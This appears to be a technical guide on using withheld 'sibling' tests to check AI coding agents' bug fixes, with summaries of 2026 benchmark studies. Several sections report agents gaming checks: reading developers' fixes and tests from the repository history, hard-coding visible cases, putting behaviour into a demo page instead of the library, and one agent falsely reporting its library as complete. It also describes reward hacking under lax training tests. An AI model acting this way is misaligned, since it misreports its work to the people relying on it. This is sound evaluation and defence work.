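An issue may describe several behaviors, and a single test can easily cover only one. *SWE-Doctor* began with an experiment on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified. With GPT-5.4, the simple agent mini-SWE-agent resolved 74 when it wrote its own tests. When the researchers replaced that step with one of three specialized test generators, it resolved 71, 71 and 73. Even on issues where the generator's test was a valid fail-to-pass test, the agent resolved at most two more than it had with its own tests. The researchers read the cases that the agent no longer resolved and repeatedly found that the test covered only one requirement and the agent stopped when it passed.

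The system lists the behaviors that the issue states and writes a test for each. It leaves out anything the issue doesn't mention, to avoid adding requirements. It then runs each failing test in a debugger and gives the agent a report of where and how the program went wrong. Before submitting, the agent must check that it has dealt with every item on the list.

Averaged over five models, this raised mini-SWE-agent's success rate from 73.7% to 75.7% on the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, and from 50.5% to 59.4% on those in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The cost per issue rose from $0.23 to $0.43 on Verified and from $0.52 to $0.64 on Pro.

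The contribution of the extra tests is less clear. On 50 issues from SWE-bench Pro, the full system resolved 56% and versions with a single generated test resolved 46–48%, a difference of four or five issues. On issues with valid fail-to-pass tests, using multiple tests raised the reported success rate from 53.3% to 60.0% even without the debugger. In a sample of this size, those percentages fit 8 and 9 issues out of 15, so the gain is a single issue.

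SWE-Doctor's agent also sees the sibling tests and works from them. They may lead to a better fix, but a reviewer would still need a held-out test to judge it. The system keeps only tests that fail on the old code, so it relies on the project's existing suite to catch regressions.

### Checking the sibling before using it

Models often write invalid tests. Tao and colleagues asked several models for a test of each issue in SWE-bench Verified, and counted how often it was fail-to-pass with the reference fix. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded for 87.8% of the issues and the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 22.2%. Training the Qwen model specifically to write tests raised its rate to 62.2%. A sibling has to be right about a condition that the issue may not even mention, so it deserves at least as much checking:

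1. Find the sentence in the issue or the documentation that gives the expected outcome. If there isn't one, the test is probably a new demand.
2. Write down the expected outcome before running the candidate fix, so that its answer can't influence yours.
3. Check a result that users of the code can see, and leave open what the requirement leaves open. Tao and colleagues tell their test-writing agent to demand exact wording only where the issue, the documentation or an existing test specifies it. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes a Django test that breaks this rule by requiring the precise text of a warning that the task never specified. The SWE-ABS system of Yu and colleagues has a language model look for such details in new tests and loosen them.
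4. Predict the result on the faulty code, and then run the test there. The test for February 2000 should fail, and the one for 1900 should pass.
5. If the test fails, read the message. *ReProAgent* (2026), a system that writes tests from bug reports, accepts a failing test only after checking that the failure matches the report. SWE-Doctor discards tests that fail before they reach the relevant code, for example because a library is missing.
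6. If the test passes on the faulty code, find a wrong fix that it rejects. Fix B does this for 1900. Otherwise the test may be incapable of failing.
7. Run it on the reference fix, if there is one, or compare the expected outcome with a trusted implementation. In Python, `calendar.monthrange(1900, 2)[1]` gives 28.
8. Ask someone who hasn't seen the fix to read the test beside the requirement, and store it where the agent can't read it.

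## Keeping the sibling test out of the repair loop

A sibling test is an independent check on a fix only if neither its text nor its result helped shape that fix. Storing the test where the agent can't read it keeps the text hidden, but the result can still reach the agent if somebody runs the test too early or passes the outcome on.

### Running the withheld test

1. Finish the repair. The agent has stopped, and so has every program it started.
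2. Apply the fix to a clean copy of the code from before the repair.
3. Restore the project's test files to their original state.
4. Add the sibling.
5. Confirm that the test runner found the sibling and ran it.
6. Record the verdict, and keep it from the agent.

For the February fix, with `BASE` standing for the last commit before the repair:

```
# in the agent's copy, after the agent has stopped
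git diff BASE -- days.py > /review/fix.patch
git clone . /review/check

# in the clean copy
cd /review/check
git checkout BASE
git apply /review/fix.patch
cp /review/siblings/test_february_1900.py .
pytest --collect-only test_february_1900.py   # should list one test
pytest test_february_1900.py
```

Running the sibling test only after the agent has finished means that the verdict applies to the version under review. If the test runs earlier, the agent may change the code afterwards, or find the test file and read it. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) describes a test harness that adds the developers' tests only after the agent's process has exited. If the agent runs out of time, the harness also ends every program the agent started, because one of them could keep editing files.

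*The clean copy* exposes a fix that works only in the agent's own directory, perhaps because the agent installed a package there and never declared it. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, freezes only the files that the task asks for and checks them on a separate offline system, without any packages the agent added. Copying can also leave out part of the fix. `git diff` omits new files that git isn't tracking, so a correct fix that puts its leap-year rule in a new module would fail with an import error. Running `git add` on such files, and naming them in the `git diff` command, avoids this.

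*Restoring the test files* stops the agent's edits from weakening or blocking the tests. In the commands above, the patch contains only `days.py`, so the original test files come with the clean copy. Yang, Yu and Desell grade in the agent's own directory, so their harness has to restore every file that the developers' tests will change. It also deletes any file the agent created with the same name as a new test file. If the tests still can't be added, the harness records a failure. A benchmark needs a rule like this, but a reviewer should resolve the conflict and run the test again, because a file-name clash doesn't show whether the leap-year fix is correct. Any changes the agent made to `conftest.py`, pytest's configuration file, are also worth checking, because they can make pytest skip tests.

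The harness confirms that the sibling test ran, because a test runner might report success without having tested anything. By default, pytest only collects functions whose names begin with `test`, so it would ignore a sibling called `february_1900`. The harness therefore lists the collected tests before running them and counts an empty list as a failure.

Where the sibling test is stored also matters. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B 60 times on tasks from SWE-bench Pro, leaving the repository's history and the network open. In 19 runs the agent cheated, mostly by finding the developers' fix in the history, and in 13 it read the developers' tests. When they removed the history and blocked the network, they found no cheating, and resolved tasks fell from 39 to 30. A sibling test stored on another branch of the same repository is therefore not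 withheld from the agent.

### What a failure message gives away

When fix C (29 days every fourth year) fails the test for 1900, pytest prints something like this:

```
assert 29 == 28
  where 29 = days_in_month(1900, 2)
```

An agent that reads this can add a special case for 1900 without learning anything about century years.

Fawcett (2026), in *Rebuild Dossier*, reports a leak of this kind from experiments where agents rebuilt web applications. The agents could rerun a withheld test, and its failed assertions showed the expected value. Fawcett first described the leak as closed, then published a correction. The repair had given the agents the information they were missing, but they could still run the withheld tests, and did so two to five more times. The experiments were small and all run by one researcher, but a single run is enough to show that an error message can contain the answer.

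Even a message shortened to "failed" can reveal the expected answer. The test's name, `test_february_1900`, gives the year, and February has either 28 or 29 days, so an agent whose function returns 29 for 1900 can infer that the expected answer is 28.

### Why feedback uses a test up

Suppose the agent submits fix C, the sibling test for 1900 fails, and the reviewer tells the agent. In response, the agent writes fix D, which gives February 29 days every fourth year but never in a century year.

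Fix D passes both tests that the reviewer has run, but it is wrong for 2000. The feedback improved the function for the years 2001 to 2400, where it now gets one February wrong instead of three. But it also introduced an error for 2000, which fix C got right, and rerunning the test for 1900 can't reveal that error.

If the agent revises its fix until the sibling test passes, passing it is no better evidence of a correct fix than passing the shown test. Once the agent sees the sibling's result, that sibling counts as a shown test, and the next fix needs a fresh one. The old sibling can still go into the project's test suite to catch regressions.

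The sibling test's verdict can reach the agent indirectly. A build server may run the sibling on every commit and publish a log that the agent can read. The agent may also keep notes between sessions, which is why Yang, Yu and Desell start every run with a new configuration directory and no saved sessions. A reviewer can accidentally pass the verdict on by starting a new session with the original request and adding "remember the century years".

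Each round of feedback uses up one sibling test, and the final fix needs another that was not used for feedback. Writing the tests together is easiest, because a reviewer who has read the calendar rule closely enough to test 1900 has also read the part that covers 2000.

The alternative is to discard the failed fix and start a new agent on the original code with the original request. The new agent sees nothing about the verdict, so the same sibling test can check its fix. The limit on repeated attempts still applies because some wrong fixes may pass both tests.

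### Returning only pass or fail

Ahmed and colleagues tried a seemingly reasonable compromise, which was to hide the test but report whether it passed. Their refinement loop revised a fix until it passed a machine-written test. They ran the loop in three ways and judged the fixes that had newly passed with the developers' tests, which the loop never ran. The hints in the table are the suspected faulty line, the relevant line of the issue and a function the model had asked to see.

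| What the model received | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: newly passing fixes that failed the developers' tests | GPT-4o: the same |
|---|---|---|
| The test and the hints | 14 of 22 (63.6%) | 13 of 22 (59.1%) |
| The hints, but not the test | 13 of 18 (72.2%) | 12 of 17 (70.6%) |
| Only whether the test passed | 8 of 14 (57.1%) | 11 of 16 (68.8%) |

These samples are too small to rank the three methods. If one more of Claude's 14 fixes had failed, its overfitting rate would have risen from 57.1% to 64.3%, above the rate with the test in full view. The 95% confidence interval for 8 out of 14 is about 29% to 82%. Combining the two models' results gives rates of 61%, 71% and 63%, so there is no sign that hiding the test reliably lowers overfitting.

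Hiding everything except the result reduced the number of wrong fixes that passed from 27 to 19 across both models. But the number of correct fixes that passed also fell, from 17 to 11, so a passing fix was no more likely to be correct than before.

Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a model can get past a test by seeing only whether it passed or failed. With up to 15 rounds, the model can keep changing the code until the test passes.

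### When agents can query the checks

In *Building to the Test* (June 2026), Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz studied what changes when an agent can run the final checks without limit. They reported 18 runs of GitHub's Copilot command-line agent, half with Claude Opus 4.7 and half with GPT-5.5. In every run, the agent received a working data table written for one web framework, React, and had to rebuild it as a reusable library for another, Angular.

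The researchers had 222 tests of the table's behavior, all of which the original table passed. A library like this does nothing visible until a program uses it, so the tests operated a small demonstration page. In 12 of the runs, the agent could run the tests while it worked. It saw each test's name and result, but never its code. In half of these runs, the instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the other half, the instructions omitted that warning and some of the advice on how to work.

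The researchers also checked whether the demonstration page used the library for four functions: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around by keyboard.

| Access to the tests | Runs | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs where the page bypassed the library for at least one function |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 148 to 189 | 0 |
| Yes, with the warning | 6 | 221 or 222 in five runs, 161 in one | 2 |
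| Yes, without the warning | 6 | 221 or 222 | 5 |

Access to the tests raised the scores to nearly perfect, and the behavior did improve. But in 7 of the 12 runs, the agent had put some of that behavior directly into the demonstration page. The library had no working code for 8 of the affected functions, and for another 12 it had code that the page never called.

To confirm this, the researchers disabled the library's code for resizing columns in two runs that had each passed all 29 resizing tests. One run still passed all 29 because the demonstration page had its own copy of the code, while the other failed 12. In a third run, the agent had put everything into a single file of 1,758 lines and built no library, but its final report listed the library's components as complete.

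The agent that scored 161 never ran the tests. It opened the help text for the test command, built a proper library and stopped. Its score was in the same range as those of the runs that had no access. This suggests that running the tests caused the difference in scores, although a single run can't establish it.

Unlike fix A, which is fitted to 2024, the agents' code wasn't fitted to a few inputs. The tests were accurate and covered a lot of behavior, but none checked that the library was reusable. A held-out sibling test for that requirement could load the library into a second small program, and would have failed wherever the library lacked the function.

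Ma and colleagues leave open how common this is. They studied one task, a large rebuilding job rather than a bug fix, with three runs per model in each setting. Behavior also varied by model. With the warning in place, Claude used the library in every run, while GPT-5.5 bypassed it in both runs where it used the tests.

### Reading a gap between visible and held-out scores

Other benchmarks let an agent test its work against some of the checks and hold back the rest, as MirrorCode does with its dual tests. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build, extend or improve other agents. In the building tasks, an agent could submit its work repeatedly and get scores and comments on two visible cases. The researchers then froze the work and ran it on six held-out cases, and a language model graded the results.

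Eleven of the building attempts finished with a visible score of at least 90 out of 100 but averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases. One of them had hard-coded the two visible cases. Tailoring explains only part of this gap. The held-out cases are designed to cover parts of the requirement that the visible ones omit, and 58% of the held-out runs that the researchers traced in the building tasks failed basic validity checks, nearly always because the program crashed or ran out of time.

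The improvement tasks allow a fairer comparison because the visible and held-out cases come from the same pool. The selected versions gained an average of 13.1 points over the starting agent on the visible cases and 1.8 points on the held-out ones. Some of that difference would appear even without tailoring, because the benchmark keeps the version with the best visible score, and the best of several noisy scores is usually inflated by luck. But on one task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did tailor to the visible cases, matching keywords to prepared instructions for the kinds of request it had seen. This gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the held-out ones.

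Showing the agent some test cases is still worthwhile. In a repeat of two building tasks, with three attempts per setting, giving the agent two visible cases instead of none raised the average held-out score by 34.3 points on one task and 29.3 on the other. Adding two more brought no further improvement. A reviewer with several sibling tests could give the agent one or two and withhold the rest.

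Cole and colleagues explain why a gap between scores on visible and hidden cases doesn't by itself prove overfitting. On the 21 OWE-Bench tasks where they could score both, the finished work of 14 models averaged 18 points higher on the visible cases. But the hidden cases may be harder or differ by design, and the agents may have had the answers to the visible ones. On five of the nine tasks where both kinds of case came from the same source, the gap was 3.1 points or less.

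Their control is to score a fixed reference design on the same two sets of cases. If *V* is a score on the visible cases and *H* a score on the hidden ones, the excess gap is

(*V*<sub>agent</sub> − *H*<sub>agent</sub>) − (*V*<sub>reference</sub> − *H*<sub>reference</sub>).

Suppose an agent scores 80 on the visible cases and 60 on the hidden ones, while the reference design scores 90 and 80. The agent's gap is 20 points and the reference's is 10. The reference's gap can't come from the agent's tailoring, so we subtract it from the agent's gap, which leaves an excess of 10 points.

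Cole and colleagues applied this control to six models on one task, designing concrete buildings. The agents' gap exceeded that of the best-known designs by 0.107 on a scale where 1 is the target (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.187). About half of this excess was associated with building size, which counts for more in the hidden set, so even the corrected gap doesn't measure overfitting alone.

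The control needs graded scores. With pass/fail tests, a correct reference fix passes every valid test, so it has no gap to subtract, however hard the sibling is. A team could instead ask several agents to fix the bug without seeing either test. If their fixes fail the sibling much more often than the shown test, the sibling is probably just harder.

More checking against the visible cases doesn't seem to close the gap. Cole and colleagues gave new runs one more hour to improve finished work on two tasks, and told half of the runs to submit only changes that raised the visible score. Those runs scored no higher on the hidden cases than the others. In 80 of the 92 runs that made the work worse, the visible score stayed the same or rose.

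### When a lax test is the training reward

Reinforcement learning repeats this feedback over thousands of tasks. A model attempts a task, the training program runs the task's tests, and an attempt that passes makes similar behavior more likely. The test results shape the model even if it never reads the tests, so a test used as a reward is no longer held out for that model.

Liu and colleagues examined 17,861 training tasks with fail-to-pass tests. On 5,351 of them (30%), a plausible but wrong patch based only on the issue could still earn the full reward. They strengthened the tests for 4,909 of these tasks. The reference fix had to pass the new tests, and each added check had to follow from the issue or from established public behavior.

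They then trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original tests and the other with the strengthened ones. When all eight attempts in a group passed a task's tests, the task counted as mastered and dropped out of training.

| | Original tests | Strengthened tests |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks mastered by step 250 | 40.9% | 29.0% |
| Success on SWE-bench Verified | At most 55.5% up to step 350 | 59.1% at step 200 |

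The copy trained with the lax tests appeared to master more tasks but did worse on new problems at every checkpoint where the researchers compared the two. They attribute the difference in mastered tasks to false successes, in which the model was rewarded without fixing the bug. A lax test can do harm here by rewarding wrong patches and by removing a task from training before the model has learned to solve it.

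Liu and colleagues note that most of their comparisons use one training run per setting, so chance may account for some of the 3.6-point difference. They also used the same SWE-bench Verified problems to choose among versions of their models. The developers' tests for those problems are often lax themselves, so both success rates probably include some wrong fixes.

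## Using code structure to find conditions the test misses

Withholding a sibling test does little good if it runs the same code as the shown test under nearly the same condition. You can find some better conditions in the wording of a requirement, as with the exceptions in the calendar rule, and others in the structure of the code. A bug in one function often affects several parts of a program, and a test usually reaches that function through only one of them.

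*Structural context* means facts about how code is connected, such as which functions call which, which pieces of code do the same job, and which tests run which code. An agent with these facts may write a broader fix. A reviewer can use them to find code that the shown test never ran and write a sibling test for it.

### A helper with three callers

Suppose three functions in the billing program call `add_month`, the function that crashed on 31 January:

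```
test_renewal  -->  renew_subscription  --+
                   send_reminder       --+-->  add_month
test_trial    -->  extend_trial        --+

                   print_invoice             (has its own date code)
```

A *call graph* has an arrow from each function to every function it calls. Adding the tests turns this graph into a *code-to-test dependency map*. Someone who has changed a function can follow the arrows backwards from it to find the tests that might reveal a mistake.

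The shown test, `test_renewal`, renews a subscription billed on 31 January 2023 and expects 28 February. An agent could pass it by correcting the date inside `renew_subscription` and leaving `add_month` alone. The other two callers of `add_month` would then still crash on 31 January. The existing `test_trial` runs both `extend_trial` and `add_month`, but it uses 10 March, so it wouldn't reveal the crash. No test runs `send_reminder`, so a good sibling test would send a reminder to a customer billed on 31 January.

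Changing `add_month` itself can also cause problems because it affects all three callers. If `extend_trial` used to catch the `ValueError` and add 30 days instead, its results will change, and someone has to decide whether that change is wanted.

### Listing the related code

CoHarden, the repair system in *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, gives its agent a list of related code to look for once it has written its first test. The list works equally well for a reviewer:

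| Relation to the faulty code | Examples from CoHarden's prompt | In the billing program |
|---|---|---|
| Callers | Whatever calls the faulty function | `send_reminder`, `extend_trial` |
| Parallel implementations | Versions for different backends, subclass overrides | The date code in `print_invoice` |
| Mirrored operations | Encode and decode, printers for different formats | `subtract_month`, which finds the previous billing date |
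| Companion methods | Add and clear | `add_year`, for annual plans |

A reviewer can search for them like this:

1. Search for the name of the faulty function and look at every file that mentions it.
2. Repeat the search with each caller's name, because users may reach the bug through a chain of calls.
3. Search for the operation as well as the name. `print_invoice` never mentions `add_month`, but it probably changes the month in a similar way.
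4. Run the shown test with a coverage tool and mark the places on the list that it runs.
5. Pick an unmarked place and check that the requirement applies there. Then write a sibling test that goes through it under the condition that caused the original failure.

For the billing program, the commands might be:

```
grep -rln 'add_month' --include='*.py' .       # files that mention it
grep -rn 'replace(month=' --include='*.py' .   # code that does the same job
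coverage run -m pytest test_renewal.py
coverage report --show-missing                 # lines the shown test never ran
```

The requirement check matters because related code can have different rules. If `add_year` only replaces the year, it crashes when given 29 February 2024. The requirement for `add_month` doesn't cover adding years, and both 28 February and 1 March 2025 are reasonable results. Until somebody chooses one, a test for either date would add a new requirement.

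CoHarden's agent has to add at least one assertion to its test for each related place it finds, and to correct every place that shares the fault. Under the prompt for later rounds, it must search again for every name its fix touches, and either correct each file it finds but hasn't edited or explain why that file is unaffected. This conflicts with another instruction in the same prompt, that every file in the patch should appear in the issue's text or error trace, because related files often don't appear in either.

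The study never removed only the list, so we can't tell how much it contributes. After the round that introduces the list, CoHarden had resolved no more issues than an agent that wrote a test and a fix together without it. CoHarden's success rate rose from 61.0% to 67.8% one round later, after the agent had also seen wrong fixes that its test accepted. Asking for related code may therefore achieve little by itself, although the two versions differed in other steps too.

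### Choosing which existing tests to run

Tools can build the dependency map automatically. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) describes one for Python that reads the source files without running them and records function calls, imports and class inheritance. The tool then links tests to code mainly by file name, so `test_billing.py` goes with `billing.py`. If several files match, it prefers the one in the nearest directory.

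When a file changes, the tool gives each possibly affected test a score:

score = 0.7 × weight + 0.3 × confidence.

The weight depends on how the test is connected to the changed code, and the confidence on how reliable that kind of connection is. The default values give these scores:

| Connection to the changed code | Weight | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test is linked directly to it | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.965 |
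| The test depends on the file | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.710 |
| The test reaches it through one to three calls | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.658 |
| The test imports the file | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.485 |

If a test has several connections, the tool uses the highest score. By default, it selects at most 50 tests. Alonso and colleagues chose the numbers by judgment, then adjusted them in trials. The tool can miss connections that a program makes only while running, such as a call to a function whose name it reads from a settings file.

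The agent receives the map as a text file, with short instructions to fix the bug, look up the related tests, run them and repair any failures. Alonso and colleagues tried this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder 30B that runs on a home computer. They compared this setup with the same model given no extra instructions, and with the same model told to write tests first but given no map.

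| | No extra instructions | Test-first instructions | Test-first instructions and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Tasks with a patch | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Existing tests broken | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 26 | 25 | 25 |

The map reduced the share of broken tests by 70%, but almost as many patches as before broke something. Most of the reduction comes from two tasks, which account for 402 of the 562 tests broken without extra instructions. On one, the agent with the map broke 12 tests instead of 322, and on the other it produced no patch and so broke none. Without those two tasks, the shares of broken tests are 1.81% and 1.74%.

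The harm from test-first instructions is just as concentrated. Four tasks account for 683 of the 799 broken tests, and without them the rate is 1.58%. The averages therefore depend on very few patches. These figures don't prove that the map is useless or the instructions harmless, because leaving out a method's worst tasks makes it look better. A patch that breaks every test has probably stopped the program from loading, which running almost any test would reveal, with or without a map.

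Alonso and colleagues suggest that the long test-first instructions used up the small model's limited context and led it to change more files. They didn't test for statistical significance, and they note that larger models may behave differently. With another small model on 25 tasks, the map raised resolved issues from 6 to 8, and no patch broke an existing test with or without it.

In the 100-task experiment, every patch that broke an existing test also failed the hidden tests for its issue. A reviewer without hidden tests should still run the existing tests, but the gaps in the map may be more useful, because a function that no test reaches, such as `send_reminder`, is a natural place for a sibling test.

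### Finding every place with the same fault

Programmers often repeat a mistake in places where the code does a similar job. One bug in Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, involved three lines in a mathematics library. Each line requested all the parameters of a problem when it needed only the ones without fixed values. The failing test crashed at the first line and never ran the other two.

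*SIBLINGREPAIR* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) identifies 77 bugs in Defects4J that developers fixed with similar edits in several places, which it calls siblings. These siblings are pieces of code, not tests. In 61% of these bugs, the failing tests don't run every faulty place, partly because a test stops when it crashes. A reviewer should therefore measure the shown test's coverage on the fixed code, where it can run to the end.

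Their system, SiblingRepair, looks for the other places as follows:

1. It ranks suspicious lines by comparing what the failing and passing tests run.
2. For each suspicious line, it gathers all the code that any test runs and keeps the 100 places with the most similar wording.
3. It narrows these down with a model that compares the meaning of code.
4. A language model decides which of the remaining places share the fault and patches them together.
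5. If that fails, the system tries one function at a time. It keeps a partial patch if a failing test now passes or gets further before it fails.

For the bug with three faulty lines, this reduced 639 possible places to 73, including the two missing lines. Before step 4, the system cut the list to 24 to fit in the prompt, and the model then found and fixed all three lines.

SiblingRepair, using DeepSeek-V3.2, correctly repaired 23 of the 77 bugs, while HERCULES, an older system for the same kind of bug, repaired 4. The search for related places may account for only part of this difference, because HERCULES doesn't use a language model and builds its patches from 11 templates.

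The system repaired somewhat more bugs, 29, when the researchers gave it one line known to be faulty. Its list then included all the faulty functions for 54 of the 77 bugs. It found a patch that passed every test for 46 of those 54, but only 29 of the patches were correct. Liu and colleagues judged correctness strictly, by comparing each patch with the developers' own, and say that some of the other 17 may be valid. But some of the patches corrected only part of the faulty code and still passed. The tests ran every faulty place but, like `test_trial` with its date in March, had no input that exposed the remaining fault.

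SiblingRepair ignores code that no test runs, because it couldn't check a repair there. This accounts for 18 of the 48 bugs it failed to repair when it started from a known faulty line. A reviewer can write the missing test, so code that no test runs should be near the top of the list.

Similarity is an imperfect guide. For one bug, the system discarded a place that needed the same fix because the surrounding code looked too different. For another, the language model picked out a harmless line that returned "not a number" as the faulty ones did. Liu and colleagues also found similar edits in only 14.2% of the Defects4J fixes that changed several places. A search for similar code could easily miss a case like Django's `escape()` and `urlize()`, where an agent changed one function but not the one that reverses it. Looking for operations that reverse each other would be a better way to find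 it.

### When more context doesn't help the agent

In *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati (2026) tested whether giving a model all the related code helps, using GPT-5-mini on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They told the model exactly which files, functions or lines the developers had changed, and added related code in various combinations. The model attempted each task once in each of 61 settings, and the researchers checked the results with the developers' hidden tests.

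With no functions or lines singled out, the choice of files had this effect:

| Code the model received | Issues resolved, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| None, only the issue | 18 |
| The files that the developers changed | 281 |
| Those files and others linked to them by imports | 297 |
| Those files and others that a language model judged relevant | 303 |

Adding related files helped fairly consistently. Adding files linked by imports gave better results than using the changed files alone in 14 of 20 matched settings, and adding files chosen by a language model did so in 19. The language model also chose fewer files, about 9 per task instead of 18.

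The call graph was less useful. Pointing out the functions that call the faulty ones, or that the faulty ones call, beat pointing out the faulty functions alone in only 4 of 15 settings. Pointing out functions chosen by a language model did so in 10 of 15, though neither difference was statistically significant. This wasn't a clean test of whether callers matter, because the model already had the full text of the files and the call graph covered only those files. The call graph highlighted certain functions without adding any code, and when the model was given only the changed files, callers in other files were left out.

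Highlighting more lines often led the model to resolve fewer issues. With ten lines highlighted on either side of the faulty ones, it resolved about three fewer issues on average than with none highlighted, and 21 fewer in the worst case. Sepidband and colleagues suggest that the model benefits from broad context while working out how the program fits together, but needs a narrow focus once it starts editing.

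In this study, leaving out context lost more issues than adding extra context. In the extreme case, removing all the code lost 263 of the 281 issues that the model could resolve with the changed files. Leaving out only the related files, with everything else the same, lost at most 25, and highlighting extra lines lost at most 21.

Context also costs money. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *OwlPath*, describe a tool from their own company that can follow whole chains of calls and class relationships in a single query. It also gives the agent a short summary of the project. They used DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a small set of tasks from SWE-bench Pro and compared an agent that could use the tool when it wanted to with one that had its results forced into every prompt:

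| | Runs | Successful | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code search, including callers | 18 | 12 (66.7%) | 1.99 million |
| OwlPath available when the agent wanted it | 19 | 13 (68.4%) | 1.42 million |
| OwlPath's results in every prompt | 16 | 11 (68.8%) | 2.84 million |

Forcing the information on the agent doubled the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) with no real gain in success. The comparison doesn't show much about how an agent performs without code structure, because even the agent in the top row could look up callers. The measure of success also seems weak, since all 18 patches in a second trial met it but only 13 were correct.

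Zhang and colleagues also tested how well OwlPath finds related code, which matters more to a reviewer. OwlPath found 69% of the answers to questions about indirect callers and 80% of the answers to questions about which classes implement an interface, while a plain text search found none. But over all 37 questions, OwlPath found only 28.8% of the answers, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that a list from such a tool is complete.

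### Sharing the list with the agent

None of these experiments measured whether structural context makes fixes less likely to fail sibling tests. Alonso and colleagues counted existing tests that broke, Liu and colleagues compared patches with the developers' own, and Sepidband and colleagues counted resolved issues. It is reasonable to infer that it does, because partial fixes can pass the available tests and a list of related code shows where else to look. A team could check by giving the list to half of its agents and running the same withheld sibling tests on every fix that passes the shown test.

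The list is useful to a reviewer even if it doesn't help the agent. A sibling test that goes through `send_reminder` will catch a fix that corrected only `renew_subscription`, whether or not the agent knew about the other callers.

The reviewer can share the list of callers and still use the sibling test as a held-out check, since the agent could have found the same callers by searching the code. It is better to share the whole list. If the reviewer mentions only `send_reminder`, the agent may fix that function and overlook `extend_trial`, and a sibling test of `send_reminder` would still pass.

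A widely used helper may have hundreds of callers, too many to test one by one. The most promising targets are code that no test runs, then callers that pass in different kinds of values or use the result differently. For `add_month`, a caller that handles annual contracts starting on 31 December is a better choice than another monthly renewal.

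## What a held-out test still misses and what it wrongly rejects

A sibling test checks only one more condition, so a fix that passes it can still be wrong under others. A correct fix can also fail the test, because the test may require something that the specification leaves open. The developers' hidden tests have both problems, although most of the studies so far have used them to decide which fixes are correct.

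### Faults that the hidden tests missed

In *Are “Solved Issues” in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 fixes from three repair tools. Every fix had passed the hidden tests of SWE-bench Verified, which runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their own fix. When the researchers ran all the test files in each project, 68 of the accepted fixes (7.8%) failed. Existing tests caught these errors, so a reviewer should run a project's whole suite where time allows.

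Their tool, PatchDiff, then looked for errors that no existing test would find. It writes tests on which a candidate fix and the reference fix behave differently:

1. It runs the developers' tests and records the chain of calls from each test to the code that either fix changed.
2. It takes the first function in each chain that isn't part of a test, and keeps up to ten functions with the shortest chains.
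3. For each function, it gives a language model both fixes and the related code, and asks for a test that passes with one fix and fails with the other.
4. It runs each test 20 times with each fix. The test counts if it passes every time with one and fails at least once with the other.

One of the bugs was in SymPy, the algebra library. With automatic evaluation turned off, SymPy could not create an ordinary point because a check wrongly classified the coordinates as imaginary. The developers corrected the check. One tool's fix skipped it whenever evaluation was off, and passed the hidden tests. PatchDiff generated a test that tries to create a point with imaginary coordinates with evaluation off. This should raise an error, but the tool's fix allows it.

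PatchDiff found differences in 260 of the 877 fixes, and 215 of those had passed the developers' full suite. But a difference isn't always an error. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, often because the issue was too vague.

If the sample is typical, about 74 of the 260 fixes were definitely wrong. PatchDiff missed another 23 that failed the developers' full test suite, so about 11% of the accepted fixes were wrong in total. If all the undecided fixes were also wrong, the total would be about 31%.

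In September 2026, *SWE-Proof* reported a similar audit of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. The model's fixes passed the hidden tests on 425 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For each of these fixes, a language model then tried to write a test that the fix would fail and the reference fix would pass. It succeeded for 134, or 31.5% of the fixes that had passed. Counting those 134 as failures lowers the model's score from 85.0% to 58.2% of all tasks. The paper mistakenly reports this drop of 26.8 percentage points as the share of passing fixes.

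*SWE-Proof* counts every such test as evidence that the fix is wrong, which is too strong. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, compared 873 passing patches from a coding model's training data with the reference fixes. Of these, 169 gave a different result from the reference fix on a case that the issue described. A model reviewer judged 60 of the 169 wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. Many of the harmless ones differed only in ordering, formatting or random draws. A second model reviewer judged 88 of the 169 wrong, so the boundary between wrong and harmless is also uncertain.

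Between 29% and 52% of the differences in these two studies were errors, depending on the reviewer. If the same share of the 134 fixes in the *SWE-Proof* audit were wrong, 9% to 16% of all accepted fixes would be wrong. This estimate is rough because the three studies used different models and different methods to find differences.

### Whether formal specifications close the gap

*SWE-Proof* proposes replacing tests with proofs. A *formal specification* states a requirement in a language that a program called a verifier can check. The verifier tries to prove that code meets the specification on every input the specification covers. For example, a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib cut off the top of a histogram because the program miscalculated the area to display. The specification requires the displayed area to contain every point of the plot, with at least one point touching each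 side.

The researchers built a specification for each of the 500 tasks in three formal languages, and a version in structured English for comparison. The formal figures here are averages over the three languages:

| What the agent had | Passed the hidden tests | Also passed a stricter check | The stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the issue | 85.0% | 58.2% | A search for differences from the reference fix |
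| The specification in English | 97.8% | 80.0% | The same search |
| The formal specification | 95.1% | 94.2% | A proof against that specification |
| A formal specification it wrote itself | 84.8% | 84.7% | A proof against its own specification |

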